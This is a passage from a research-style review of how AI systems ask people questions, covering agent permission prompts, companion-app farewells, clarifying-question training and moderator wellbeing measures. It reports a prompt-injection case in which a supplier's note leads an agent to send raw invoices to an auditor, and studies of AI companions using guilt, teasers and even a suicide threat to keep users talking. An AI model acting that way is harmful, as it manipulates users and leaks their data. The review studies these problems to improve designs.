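In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Christiano's proposal to predict people's answers instead of asking for permission faces the same difficulty. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

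The same problem arises for any system that learns from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A system that treated the 97 approvals in every hundred requests as considered judgements would conclude that its user is happy with nearly anything.

### Asking fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users clearly don't approve everything automatically, and plans seem to make them think. They see the plan while changes are still easy to make, and it concerns what they want, which they know more about than the effects of a shell command.

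But the gap overstates the difference in attention. A plan contains many things to disagree with, and a user who rejects a plan may only want the steps in another order. People who ask for a plan probably also expect to discuss it. For a fair comparison, researchers would put the same dangerous step in some plans and some command prompts, then count how many people noticed it in each.

A plan also can't settle everything in advance. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and the user agreed to the task at the start,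 so only the file's history shows what is wrong.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of asking for approval on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
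| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from a log to a stated consequence, may be due to chance, since the statistical interval for the difference included zero. Because half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers were presumably more suspicious than ordinary users, who could approve dangerous actions more often with any of these designs.

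Detailed permission requests have to be rare because they take longer to answer. A hundred short prompts take about 27 minutes, and a hundred of the most detailed kind take 55. Few developers would spend an hour a day on that. Yet most products ask frequent, less informative questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that the most widely used prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, give the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Such reports can't show how often either practice leads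 to damage, but they do show that too many poor questions can leave people with no protection.

Asking less often isn't enough. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users had fewer prompts to answer but blocked no more of the seven (53.9 percent) than those who answered all 18. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only about 40 percent, mostly because they approved the actions when prompted. The experiment doesn't show why, but people who had set a rule may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

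In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. They stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) than because it was about to run a risky command (34 percent). An agent that asks about every command but never about the goal is therefore asking the wrong questions. Claude's reasons for stopping fit these preferences better. The Decoder reports that 35 percent of Claude's pauses offered a choice between approaches, 13 percent clarified a vague request, and 11 percent sought approval for an action.

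### Questions that follow a goodbye

Permission prompts hurt the company that sends them by slowing down its product, but a company that earns more when people stay longer can make money from asking questions. *Companion apps*, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are the clearest case. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

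GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, the companions used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to try to keep the user from leaving in 37.4 percent of replies. The share ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, did this in none of its replies, so companions don't have to behave this way.

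About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressed the user with questions. Others used a question to provoke guilt or curiosity, as when an AI companion mentioned a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it. These questions are meant to prolong the conversation, which any answer does, rather than to find anything out.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

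| The companion's reply | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 60 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in a line of role-play | 1.59 | 74 |

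The extra messages are poor evidence that people wanted to stay, though a company that counts messages would record them as success. They were explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone answered a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were being polite.

The teaser in the second row is the most worrying of the six. It kept people in the conversation longest and didn't measurably raise their intention to quit, so a company that tracked cancellations would see no reason to remove it. The experiment was limited because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and had known the companion for only 15 minutes. But in a further experiment, the teaser was just as effective after five minutes as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend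 on attachment.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, often by ending a message with another question. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited people willing to talk about such relationships, so the study can't show how common these tactics are, but the chats confirm that companions use them on real users over months as well as on test accounts over four messages.

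### Closing questions in general chatbots

General-purpose chatbots have had a milder version of the same problem. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with teasers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes an answer about a layered haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make", without saying what it was. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that OpenAI promised fewer such endings in its release notes that month.

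Training on approval could produce this habit, but the cause here may have been the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* describes a test that sent OpenAI's models a question known to bring out teasers, "How can I rake my yard?", 450 times without a system prompt. None of the answers contained a teaser. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seem to have started in several models at once, and the tester could no longer produce them on March 17. This suggests that someone at the company added a line to the system prompt and later changed it, although the website could have differed from the test in other ways. If so, the habit was far easier to remove than one learned in training.

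Complaints have continued with the later GPT-5.6. In a post titled *Serious Report*, one user objects that many of its replies end with two or three suggested next steps, apparently whether or not the user needs one. This is one person's impression, but any follow-up should depend on whether the user needs it.

Some closing questions help users. Search Engine Land compared how chatbots extend conversations and found that Microsoft's Copilot tends to use "If you tell me…", which asks for details that would improve its recommendation. ChatGPT most often used "If you want…", which mostly led to deals and product comparisons. A person choosing a tent may be glad of a price comparison, so a question can serve both the user and the seller.

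The two kinds of question differ in whether the assistant needs the user's answer to help with what the user came for. Copilot has to know the user's budget to recommend a laptop that fits it. If there was a warning to give about haircuts, ChatGPT already had it and should have included it in the answer. Withholding information to offer it later is a good sign that a question serves the seller.

Developers could check less obvious cases by leaving out the closing question for a random half of users. They would need to compare how many people in each half got what they came for rather than how many messages they sent, since even a useless question would add messages. If people without the question did just as well and left sooner, the question was only prolonging the conversation. The same test could help developers identify the few questions worth keeping after a goodbye, such as whether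 to save an unsaved file.

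## Simulations and user studies of systems that choose their own questions

A developer who wants an assistant to ask only useful questions needs a way to predict which questions will be useful before anyone answers them. Robotics researchers have worked on this for years, because few people will answer hundreds of questions to teach a robot how to clear a table. They write a rule that scores every possible question, and the robot asks the highest-scoring one. What the rule leaves out of the score partly determines which harms people suffer.

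Many systems that consult people still have no such rule. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 algorithms that ask a person for guidance while they look for a compromise between conflicting goals. Three use active learning, eight pick their questions at random, and four keep asking about the options that currently look best, which can trap the search among mediocre ones.

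### Volume removal and information gain

The robots in these studies represent a movement by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. A person's reward function is a list of weights, ω, that set how much each feature matters. The robot starts with many candidate lists and lowers the probability of those that fit the person's answers badly.

*Volume removal*, a popular rule when Bıyık and colleagues wrote their 2019 paper, picks the question that should eliminate the most candidates. Its score for a question is

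expected removal = 1 − Σ_q P(q)²,

where P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over all the candidates. With two options, the score peaks at 0.5, when the robot thinks both answers equally likely.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot can always get the highest possible volume removal score by asking a person to choose between two identical movements. The person has to guess, so each answer has a probability of one half. The researchers explain that volume removal had worked in practice because the software that searches for the best question usually settles on a different one.

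An answer can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can't choose. Volume removal treats the two cases alike, whereas information gain subtracts the second kind of uncertainty:

information gain = H(q) − E_ω[H(q | ω)].

H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the candidate reward functions. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

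Suppose a system learning to judge violent text has two equally likely candidate reward functions and can ask one of three questions.

| Question | Chance of "A" under the first reward function | Chance of "A" under the second | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical texts | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Two mild but clearly different texts | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
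| Two graphic texts | 99% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.92 bits |

Overall, "A" has a 50 percent chance in every row, so the robot's uncertainty is always 1 bit and volume removal scores the questions equally. The person's uncertainty is 1 bit in the first row, 0.29 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The last column is the robot's uncertainty minus the person's.

### Results with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving beside another car and tossing objects into baskets. They generated 100 random reward functions and had simulated users answer according to them, with some errors. The system learned faster with information gain on every task, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially in the early questions. But these users made exactly the kind of errors that the algorithm assumes, so the simulations can't show how well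 it works when users are bored or misled by a label.

They then tested real people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a robot arm. Everyone answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule and mixed in random order. On all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. On the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

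Each person answered both kinds of question, so differences in patience between people can't explain the result. The result is good evidence that accounting for the person's uncertainty reduces the burden of each question. Thirty questions are too few to show whether the benefit would last through a day of labeling.

The researchers also tried a third answer, "About Equal". In their model, its probability is

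P(equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

where δ is the smallest difference the person can notice, and P(A) and P(B) fall to make room for the new answer. With δ = 1, a person who values both options the same picks "About Equal" 46 percent of the time. If one option is three points better, the figure drops to 10 percent.

The extra "About Equal" answer reduced mistakes in the simulations. In three of the four tasks, ties also helped the robot learn, because a tie indicates that two options are close in value. This is an argument against labeling scales that force a choice. However, the human participants never had the "About Equal" option, and tired people might use it to avoid thinking.

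### When to stop asking

A designer can subtract a cost, c(Q), from the information gain of each question Q. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop as soon as even the best available question costs more than it tells:

stop if max_Q [information gain(Q) − c(Q)] < 0.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. If no single question is worth asking now, then no series of questions is worth asking either, provided that the robot would learn no more from each question later than it would now and that asking it would not become less burdensome.

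*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* notes that a question can be worth asking because its answer reveals what to ask next. The answer to "Who will read this?" may tell an assistant little about a report's layout, but it determines which layout questions matter. A rule that counts only the immediate benefit of the next question could therefore make the assistant stop asking too soon.

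In simulations, the stopping rule ended the questioning close to the best moment. But the researchers had set the penalty for each question by finding where learning levelled off for 100 other simulated users. They did not measure how much time or effort a question takes a person, so the result shows only that the rule works when given a suitable penalty.

### Asking only when the answer matters

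Information gain can still waste people's time on details that would change nothing. Two lists of weights may lead a robot to choose the same route, and then it has no practical reason to find out which list is right. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore compare routes instead of weights. If route P is best for one candidate user and route Q for another, the regret of choosing P for the second user is

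regret = (cost of P to the second user) / (cost of Q to the second user).

If P would take that user 30 minutes and Q would take 10, the regret is 30/10, or 3. The system also calculates the regret of choosing Q for the first user, adds the two, and weights the sum by how probable both candidates are. It then asks about the pair of routes with the highest weighted sum. When two candidates share a best route, each ratio is 1, the lowest possible, so the system has little reason to ask about them.

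In the driving task, simulated users had an average 94 percent chance of answering correctly under the maximum regret rule, compared with 84 percent under information gain. Both rules learned about equally well, but when Wilde and colleagues added more features, maximum regret led to better driving. They did not test the rule on real people. The simulated users found its questions easy because the model assumes that large differences are easy to see.

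Neither rule accounts for labelers' distress. Maximum regret might even increase it, because a safety filter's worst mistakes probably involve the most disturbing material. A system that looks for the worst possible mistake would then send labelers more descriptions of abuse and fewer borderline insults.

### A charge for exposure, or a limit

In the table of three questions, the question about graphic texts has an information gain of 0.92 bits, 0.21 more than the question about mild texts. A designer can make the system choose the mild question instead by subtracting a penalty of more than about 0.21 bits for exposure to graphic material. With a penalty of 0.25 bits, the graphic question scores 0.67 and the mild one 0.71.

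A penalty on graphic questions has less effect when there is no mild alternative. After the penalty, the graphic question is still worth 0.67 bits, well above zero, so the system asks it. If the system is uncertain about 200 separate matters that only graphic texts can settle, it may ask 200 such questions in a day, because each appears to be worth more than the penalty.

A hard limit of, say, ten graphic items per person per day would prevent this. But with only a limit, the system will pick a graphic question over a mild one for even a hundredth of a bit more information, until the labeler reaches the limit. The penalty on graphic questions steers the system toward milder ones, and the limit protects the labeler when the system can't find any, so a designer should use both.

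A penalty that rises with each similar question can lead the system to switch to milder questions or stop asking. Suppose the system subtracts 0.05 bits from the value of a graphic question for each graphic item the labeler has seen that day. It would choose the graphic question in the table for the first five items. The penalty for the sixth would be 0.25 bits, so it would switch to the mild one. With no mild alternative, it would stop before the twentieth, when the penalty would be 0.95 bits and the question would yield only 0.92. A fixed limit is still safer, because the system would accept a larger penalty for a more informative question.

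Both methods require the system to recognise graphic material before a person sees it. Classifiers can do this, but they sometimes miss graphic material, and the system would then treat the question as harmless to the overseer.

Someone also has to choose the penalty for each question and the daily limit. The penalty is measured in bits, which measure a system's uncertainty, and no study has established how many bits justify a night of lost sleep. Engineers benefit from the information without having the labelers' nightmares, so they have a reason to set the penalty too low. Labelers and clinicians can more easily understand and dispute a limit in items per day. It would make sense for them to help set that limit, and for engineers to adjust the penalty within it. The system should control neither, since it could then lower the penalty on any question to let itself ask it.

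### Targeted questions and workload

A robot can avoid some questions by watching first. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that, to gain the most information, a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. Demonstrations give it a rough idea of what the person wants, and it can then ask about the details. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information, so it makes little sense to ask for comparisons to learn what the robot could have learned by watching.

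However, people who demonstrate a task don't attend to everything. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee might keep the cup upright but forget how close it comes to a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use earlier methods to detect which features the demonstrations neglected. They keep what the robot learned about the well-taught features, erase what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assume that irrelevant objects hardly matter. Choosing questions by information gain then leads the robot to ask about the neglected features, with no further change to the rule.

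In simulations, this *informed prior* earned 13 percent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent more after ten. The researchers then tested it with 12 people, who each tried four versions of the system, with and without the informed prior and with and without an explanation. The explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about and added, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." Participants answered 20 questions per version and rated the workload from 0 to 100.

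| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The informed prior and the explanation each helped the robot learn, and the two together helped most. Only the explanation made the work feel easier. Choosing better questions can therefore save people time because they have fewer to answer, even if each answer is just as tiring. Both reductions in the table were statistically significant, but with 12 participants their exact size is uncertain.

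The explanation also steers people. Unlike the earlier example line about the injuries in reply A, it names a feature without favouring either option. But one participant was unsure how much weight to give that feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. Participants also ranked the four versions and showed no clear preference for those with explanations.

Merker and colleagues had told all participants the correct goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so they could check that the explanation improved the answers. They couldn't have checked this for a labeler who was still deciding what matters. In their simulations, adding the explanation to the standard method eventually made the robot do worse, because the answers no longer showed how people would trade the named feature against the others. They suggest widening the focus as the robot learns.

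Comparisons aren't clearly less work than demonstrations, either. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Comparisons were much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a 100-point scale), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) could be due to chance. That difference shrank from 6.8 points to 2.6 when the researchers left out physical effort.

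### Why a leading question can score well

All of these rules depend on a model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues say that their method is only as good as that model. The usual model assumes that choices depend on the options' value and random error, and has no term for wording. If the wording pushes people towards an answer, the system treats that answer as their preference.

Suppose that, because of a leading phrase, 95 percent of people with the first reward function and 90 percent of people with the second answer "A". The answer then provides only about 0.007 bits of information about which reward function a person has. But if the system predicts that only 5 percent of the second group would answer "A", it calculates that the question provides 0.71 bits. After a single "A", the probability it assigns to the first reward function rises from 50 to 95 percent, when it should rise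 to only about 51 percent.

Two such answers would raise the system's confidence to 99.7 percent, when it should be about 53 percent. The stopping rule would then probably end the questioning, because further questions would appear to add little information. A leading question can therefore mislead the system and prevent the later questions that might have exposed the mistake.

The system could learn this false belief from people's answers. Bıyık and colleagues suggest fitting the model to each user, including how noisy the user's choices are. If a template always draws attention to injuries, labelers will consistently mark the bloodier text as worse. A model that doesn't account for wording would estimate that they have a strong, clear aversion to blood. It would then rate such comparisons as easy, and a rule that favours easy questions would select more of them.

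Asking people whether a question was easy wouldn't reveal the problem. In the study by Merker and colleagues, explanations made questions feel easier because they showed people what to look at, and a leading question may feel even easier.

If the model includes the effect of wording, information gain gives the correct result. The model predicts that nearly everyone will answer "A", so the question has almost no value and the system chooses another. The formula itself doesn't favour leading questions, but somebody has to measure the effect of wording and include it in the model. The experiments on driving and robot arms largely avoided this problem by asking the same plain question every time and letting the algorithm choose only the movements.

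### Training language models to ask

A language model writes its own questions, so it has to learn both when and how to ask. Ordinary training on single replies teaches it to guess, because asking a question delays the help. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program to split a text file into words. One reply guessed the details and got them wrong, another asked about them, and a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess.

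*CollabLLM* followed *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), which trained models on what happened after a simulated user answered a clarifying question. To score a reply in *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and judged the outcome. They subtracted a penalty from the score for how much the user had to read and write, and added an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

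In a user study that followed, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants based on the same small model. Users of the trained assistant were 17.6 percent more satisfied than users of the original and finished 10.4 percent sooner. They also finished 15.6 percent sooner than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. One user of the assistant told to ask questions complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore reduced the burden on users in a way that the instruction did not, although a user of the trained assistant also complained of having to repeat information.

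In another test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training. But it also asked for clarification on 28 percent of clear questions, up from 10 percent, when it should have answered directly. The reward for interactivity may have contributed to these needless questions, because a judge could count them as good interaction.

Later projects rewarded useful information more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained models on both when and what to ask, which improved task success and shortened the dialogues. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask questions about software tasks, rewarding those that were relevant to success and that a user could realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Rewarding answerable questions could also reduce non-attitudes, since users may guess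 when they don't know the answer. However, the project tested only one round of questions and relied on an AI judge.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the value of a question by what the assistant can do with the answer:

value = E[utility of the best result after the answer] − utility of the best result now.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Asking about the food is more natural, but the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Like maximum regret, this measure assigns no value to an answer that wouldn't change the result.

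The researchers removed details from complete descriptions of photographs, then rewarded the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user. When neither model could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6 percent of the missing details and the untrained model 14.8 percent, so the improvement with questions came from better questions rather than better guessing. But each question was 22 to 37 words longer than before, so counting questions alone would have understated the burden.

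They also ran an experiment in which 76 people, over 456 sessions, tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions. With the trained assistant, participants' recreations were closer to the photograph, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that training can reduce burden, because real people decided when to stop and the researchers measured the whole interaction. Training the model with simulated users who lost patience gave it no clear advantage with impatient simulated users later.

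The study provides less evidence about steering, because the simulated users answered only from a complete description and the real participants could see the photograph. A leading question is unlikely to persuade someone looking at a red car that it is blue, but it could influence someone designing a poster who hasn't chosen a colour. To train against leading questions, developers would need simulated users who can be led, and would have to reward the assistant for identifying what those users wanted before it questioned them.

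### Testing models for bad questions

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could avoid 14 common mistakes in interviews about what people want from software. These mistakes include using jargon and asking questions that are too long, too vague or about several requirements at once.

When GPT-4o had no guidance about mistakes, people rated its follow-up questions about the same as those of trained interviewers. When researchers told GPT-4o and a human analyst which mistake to avoid, people judged that GPT-4o had avoided it better in 87 of 128 pairs (68 percent). This suggests that a model can write clear questions if it has a specific standard to meet. But a single analyst wrote the human questions for that second comparison, and the judges never had to answer the questions they read.

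Leading questions are not among the 14 mistakes, so a model could do well on this test and still steer people. *SparkMe* (2026), a study of an AI interviewer, does check for them, and counts a question as leading if it adds new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. The chatbot that praised witnesses for remembering a car that didn't exist would fail all three criteria. Read strictly, the definition would also count a helpful menu of databases as leading, because the menu mentions options the user hadn't raised.

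AI judges can apply such a standard about as consistently as people do. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared a model's ratings of interviews with those of three people experienced in qualitative research. On leading questions, the three people agreed with one another at 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings agreed with their median rating at 0.70.

A developer could therefore use a model to screen large numbers of questions for suspicious wording. This would not replace an experiment, because the text alone doesn't show whether the wording changed anyone's answer. It would also miss an assistant that asks ten fair questions but avoids the important one.

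### Separating the question from the learner

The simplest protection is to let the system choose the subject of a question but not its wording. People write a neutral template and test it against other versions, and the system fills in the two replies to compare. This works well for preference comparisons and harm ratings but less well for open conversation, since an assistant can't use a template to ask about a half-finished wedding speech.

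AI systems can follow a fixed script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes one that administered a 123-question survey. None of the three studies in the review reported an interviewer inventing questions or answer choices, or asking questions out of order. The interviewers could also explain a question on request. This helps people who are confused, but an explanation could also lead them toward a particular answer, so developers should check the explanations as well as the script.

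AI interviewers can also randomise the order of questions and answers. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer reply A, and being shown first adds ten percentage points to a reply's share. A then gets 80 percent when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second, so randomising the order gives the correct average of 70. Randomising doesn't correct for a slanted phrase in a reply, because the phrase moves with the reply.

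The last protection is to have the questions chosen by a separate program that gains nothing from any particular answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) similarly scores questions with a second model, which stays frozen throughout training. It deletes the user's reply from a conversation and measures how much this lowers the probability that the second model assigns to the correct final answer. If the model in training scored its own questions, the standard could drift as that model changed.

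This method requires a known correct answer, such as a benchmark provides, so it can't be used when a labeler is judging which reply is kinder. For such questions, developers can still keep the chooser's reward independent of which reply wins and prevent the model being trained from writing any text around the comparison. They can also learn from a fixed default question, as in the counterfactual remedy, though they would still need to test its wording on people.

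If developers reward a separate chooser for users' approval, it has the same incentive to steer users as the model it replaced. Developers could check for this by swapping the rewards, as in the proposed experiment with the patch and the rewrite. Separation also makes sense for permission prompts, where a program other than the agent could describe what the agent is about to do.

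## Protective measures and written rules, and how far they have been tested

Even under a good rule for choosing questions, people will sometimes be shown violent or hateful material. Employers try to make this easier to bear by altering the material, limiting how much of it people see, warning them about it or having a model judge it instead. Employers adopted several of these measures before researchers had tested them properly.

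### Blurring and greyscale

A greyscale filter removes colour, including the red of blood, and blurring hides details such as wounds and faces. Meta offers its moderators both. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested the filters on working moderators at Google in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, a trial summarised in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka and Takarangi, 2026). The moderators reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks, then greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37) for another two. Positive emotions rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which people found frustrating. Neither filter changed negative emotions. Because everyone saw the unfiltered images first, the improvement with greyscale could be due to an easier second fortnight or to people expecting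 the filter to help.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, let some people remove the blur from images. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, each used one of six designs to sort nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic and safe. They then said how they would feel if this were their job.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained |
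|---|---|---|
| No blur | (baseline) | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjusted with a slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, cleared in patches by clicking | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, cleared in patches by hovering | +0.4 points | 18% |

People who could reveal part of an obscured image by moving the mouse over it were about as accurate and as fast as those who saw ordinary images, and they expected significantly less exhaustion. But they were predicting how they would feel doing this work as a job after seeing only nine images. The percentages imply groups of just 30 to 38 people, and most other wellbeing measures showed no significant difference.

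In a larger test, Lewitzka and Takarangi's team randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in ordinary form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Anxiety and negative feelings rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Afterwards, people read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. Neither filter reduced these unwanted memories. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may partly explain why blurring didn't reduce the memories.

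In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 percent chose ordinary images, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Two-thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said it had softened the impact, yet their anxiety rose as much as everyone else's. People who choose a filter may already be more sensitive, so this result alone can't show that the filters did nothing. The first experiment is better evidence because it assigned formats at random.

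The researchers set the blur so that viewers could still tell what an image showed, and accuracy barely fell. People flagged an average of 13.45 of 14 clear violations with blur and 13.56 without. But if someone can recognise a corpse through the blur, it may still upset them. Hovering might avoid this because people can look at only the part they need. Employers lose little by offering it, but nine images are too few to justify raising anyone's quota.

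Other filters might do better. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that moderators had fewer negative emotions when the researchers made videos look like cartoons.

### Softening hateful text

Text is harder to blur because the harm lies in its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried hiding whom a comment attacked and replacing insults with milder phrases written by GPT-4o. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The table shows the results for four groups of 20. Emotional balance runs from −24 to +24, with higher scores for more positive feelings. Severity runs from 1 to 5.

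| What people saw | Emotional balance, before and after | Severity of hateful comments | Decisions that were correct | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0, then 2.0 | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7, then 2.7 | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18 |
| Insults softened | 10.4, then 0.2 | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4, then −0.3 | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25 |

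Mood worsened in every group, and the groups didn't differ significantly in mood or fatigue afterwards. The differences in correct decisions and deletions could also be due to chance. Softening insults clearly slowed the work, by 44 percent. Even so, three-quarters of the people who saw softened insults believed the feature had protected them. As with the image filters, people's own judgments of whether a measure helps seem unreliable.

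Interviews suggested that people who saw altered comments worried less about absorbing the opinions they were reading, a benefit that mood scales might miss. One person who read the original comments began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. The benefit might matter more over months of work than in a session of under half an hour.

All three softened versions also led people to rate the hateful comments as less severe, so a measure meant to reduce distress can steer their answers. A filter trained on those ratings would learn how people judge a politer text than the one posted. The method is better suited to deciding whether to keep or delete a comment than to rating how hateful it is.

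### Limits, rotation and breaks

A daily limit on graphic items doesn't depend on a theory of how images affect people, because people can't be disturbed by material they never see. The evidence for limits comes mostly from the surveys that linked daily exposure to worse mental health. The trials of filters changed how the material looked but kept the amount the same, so an employer can't use them to decide whether the limit should be five items or fifty.

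*Rotation*, in which people take turns with the worst material, raises a similar problem. Suppose a team of ten has to label 100 graphic texts a day. Everyone could read ten every day, or each person could read all 100 on one day in ten. Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure was associated with worse health than less frequent exposure, which favours the second schedule. But one very bad day might do more damage than ten mild ones. An employer could find out by randomly assigning teams to the two schedules and comparing their symptoms after several months. Both schedules expose ten people instead of one or two, and all ten need training in the rules for that material.

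Another idea is to keep younger people off the worst material. Das and colleagues cite advice that people under 25 may be more vulnerable to stress, but they found no sign of this in their own data, which included few people of that age.

Researchers have also tested what people should look at during breaks from disturbing material. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that pleasant videos shown during breaks reduced negative emotions. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts and looked at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures helped little, and people who had been moderators for longer fared worse. According to Park and colleagues, the first study used videos of car accidents, while the posts in the second contained threats, sexism and racism. Pleasant pictures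 may help someone recover from a crash video but not undo the effects of years of reading abuse.

### Warnings and the right to skip

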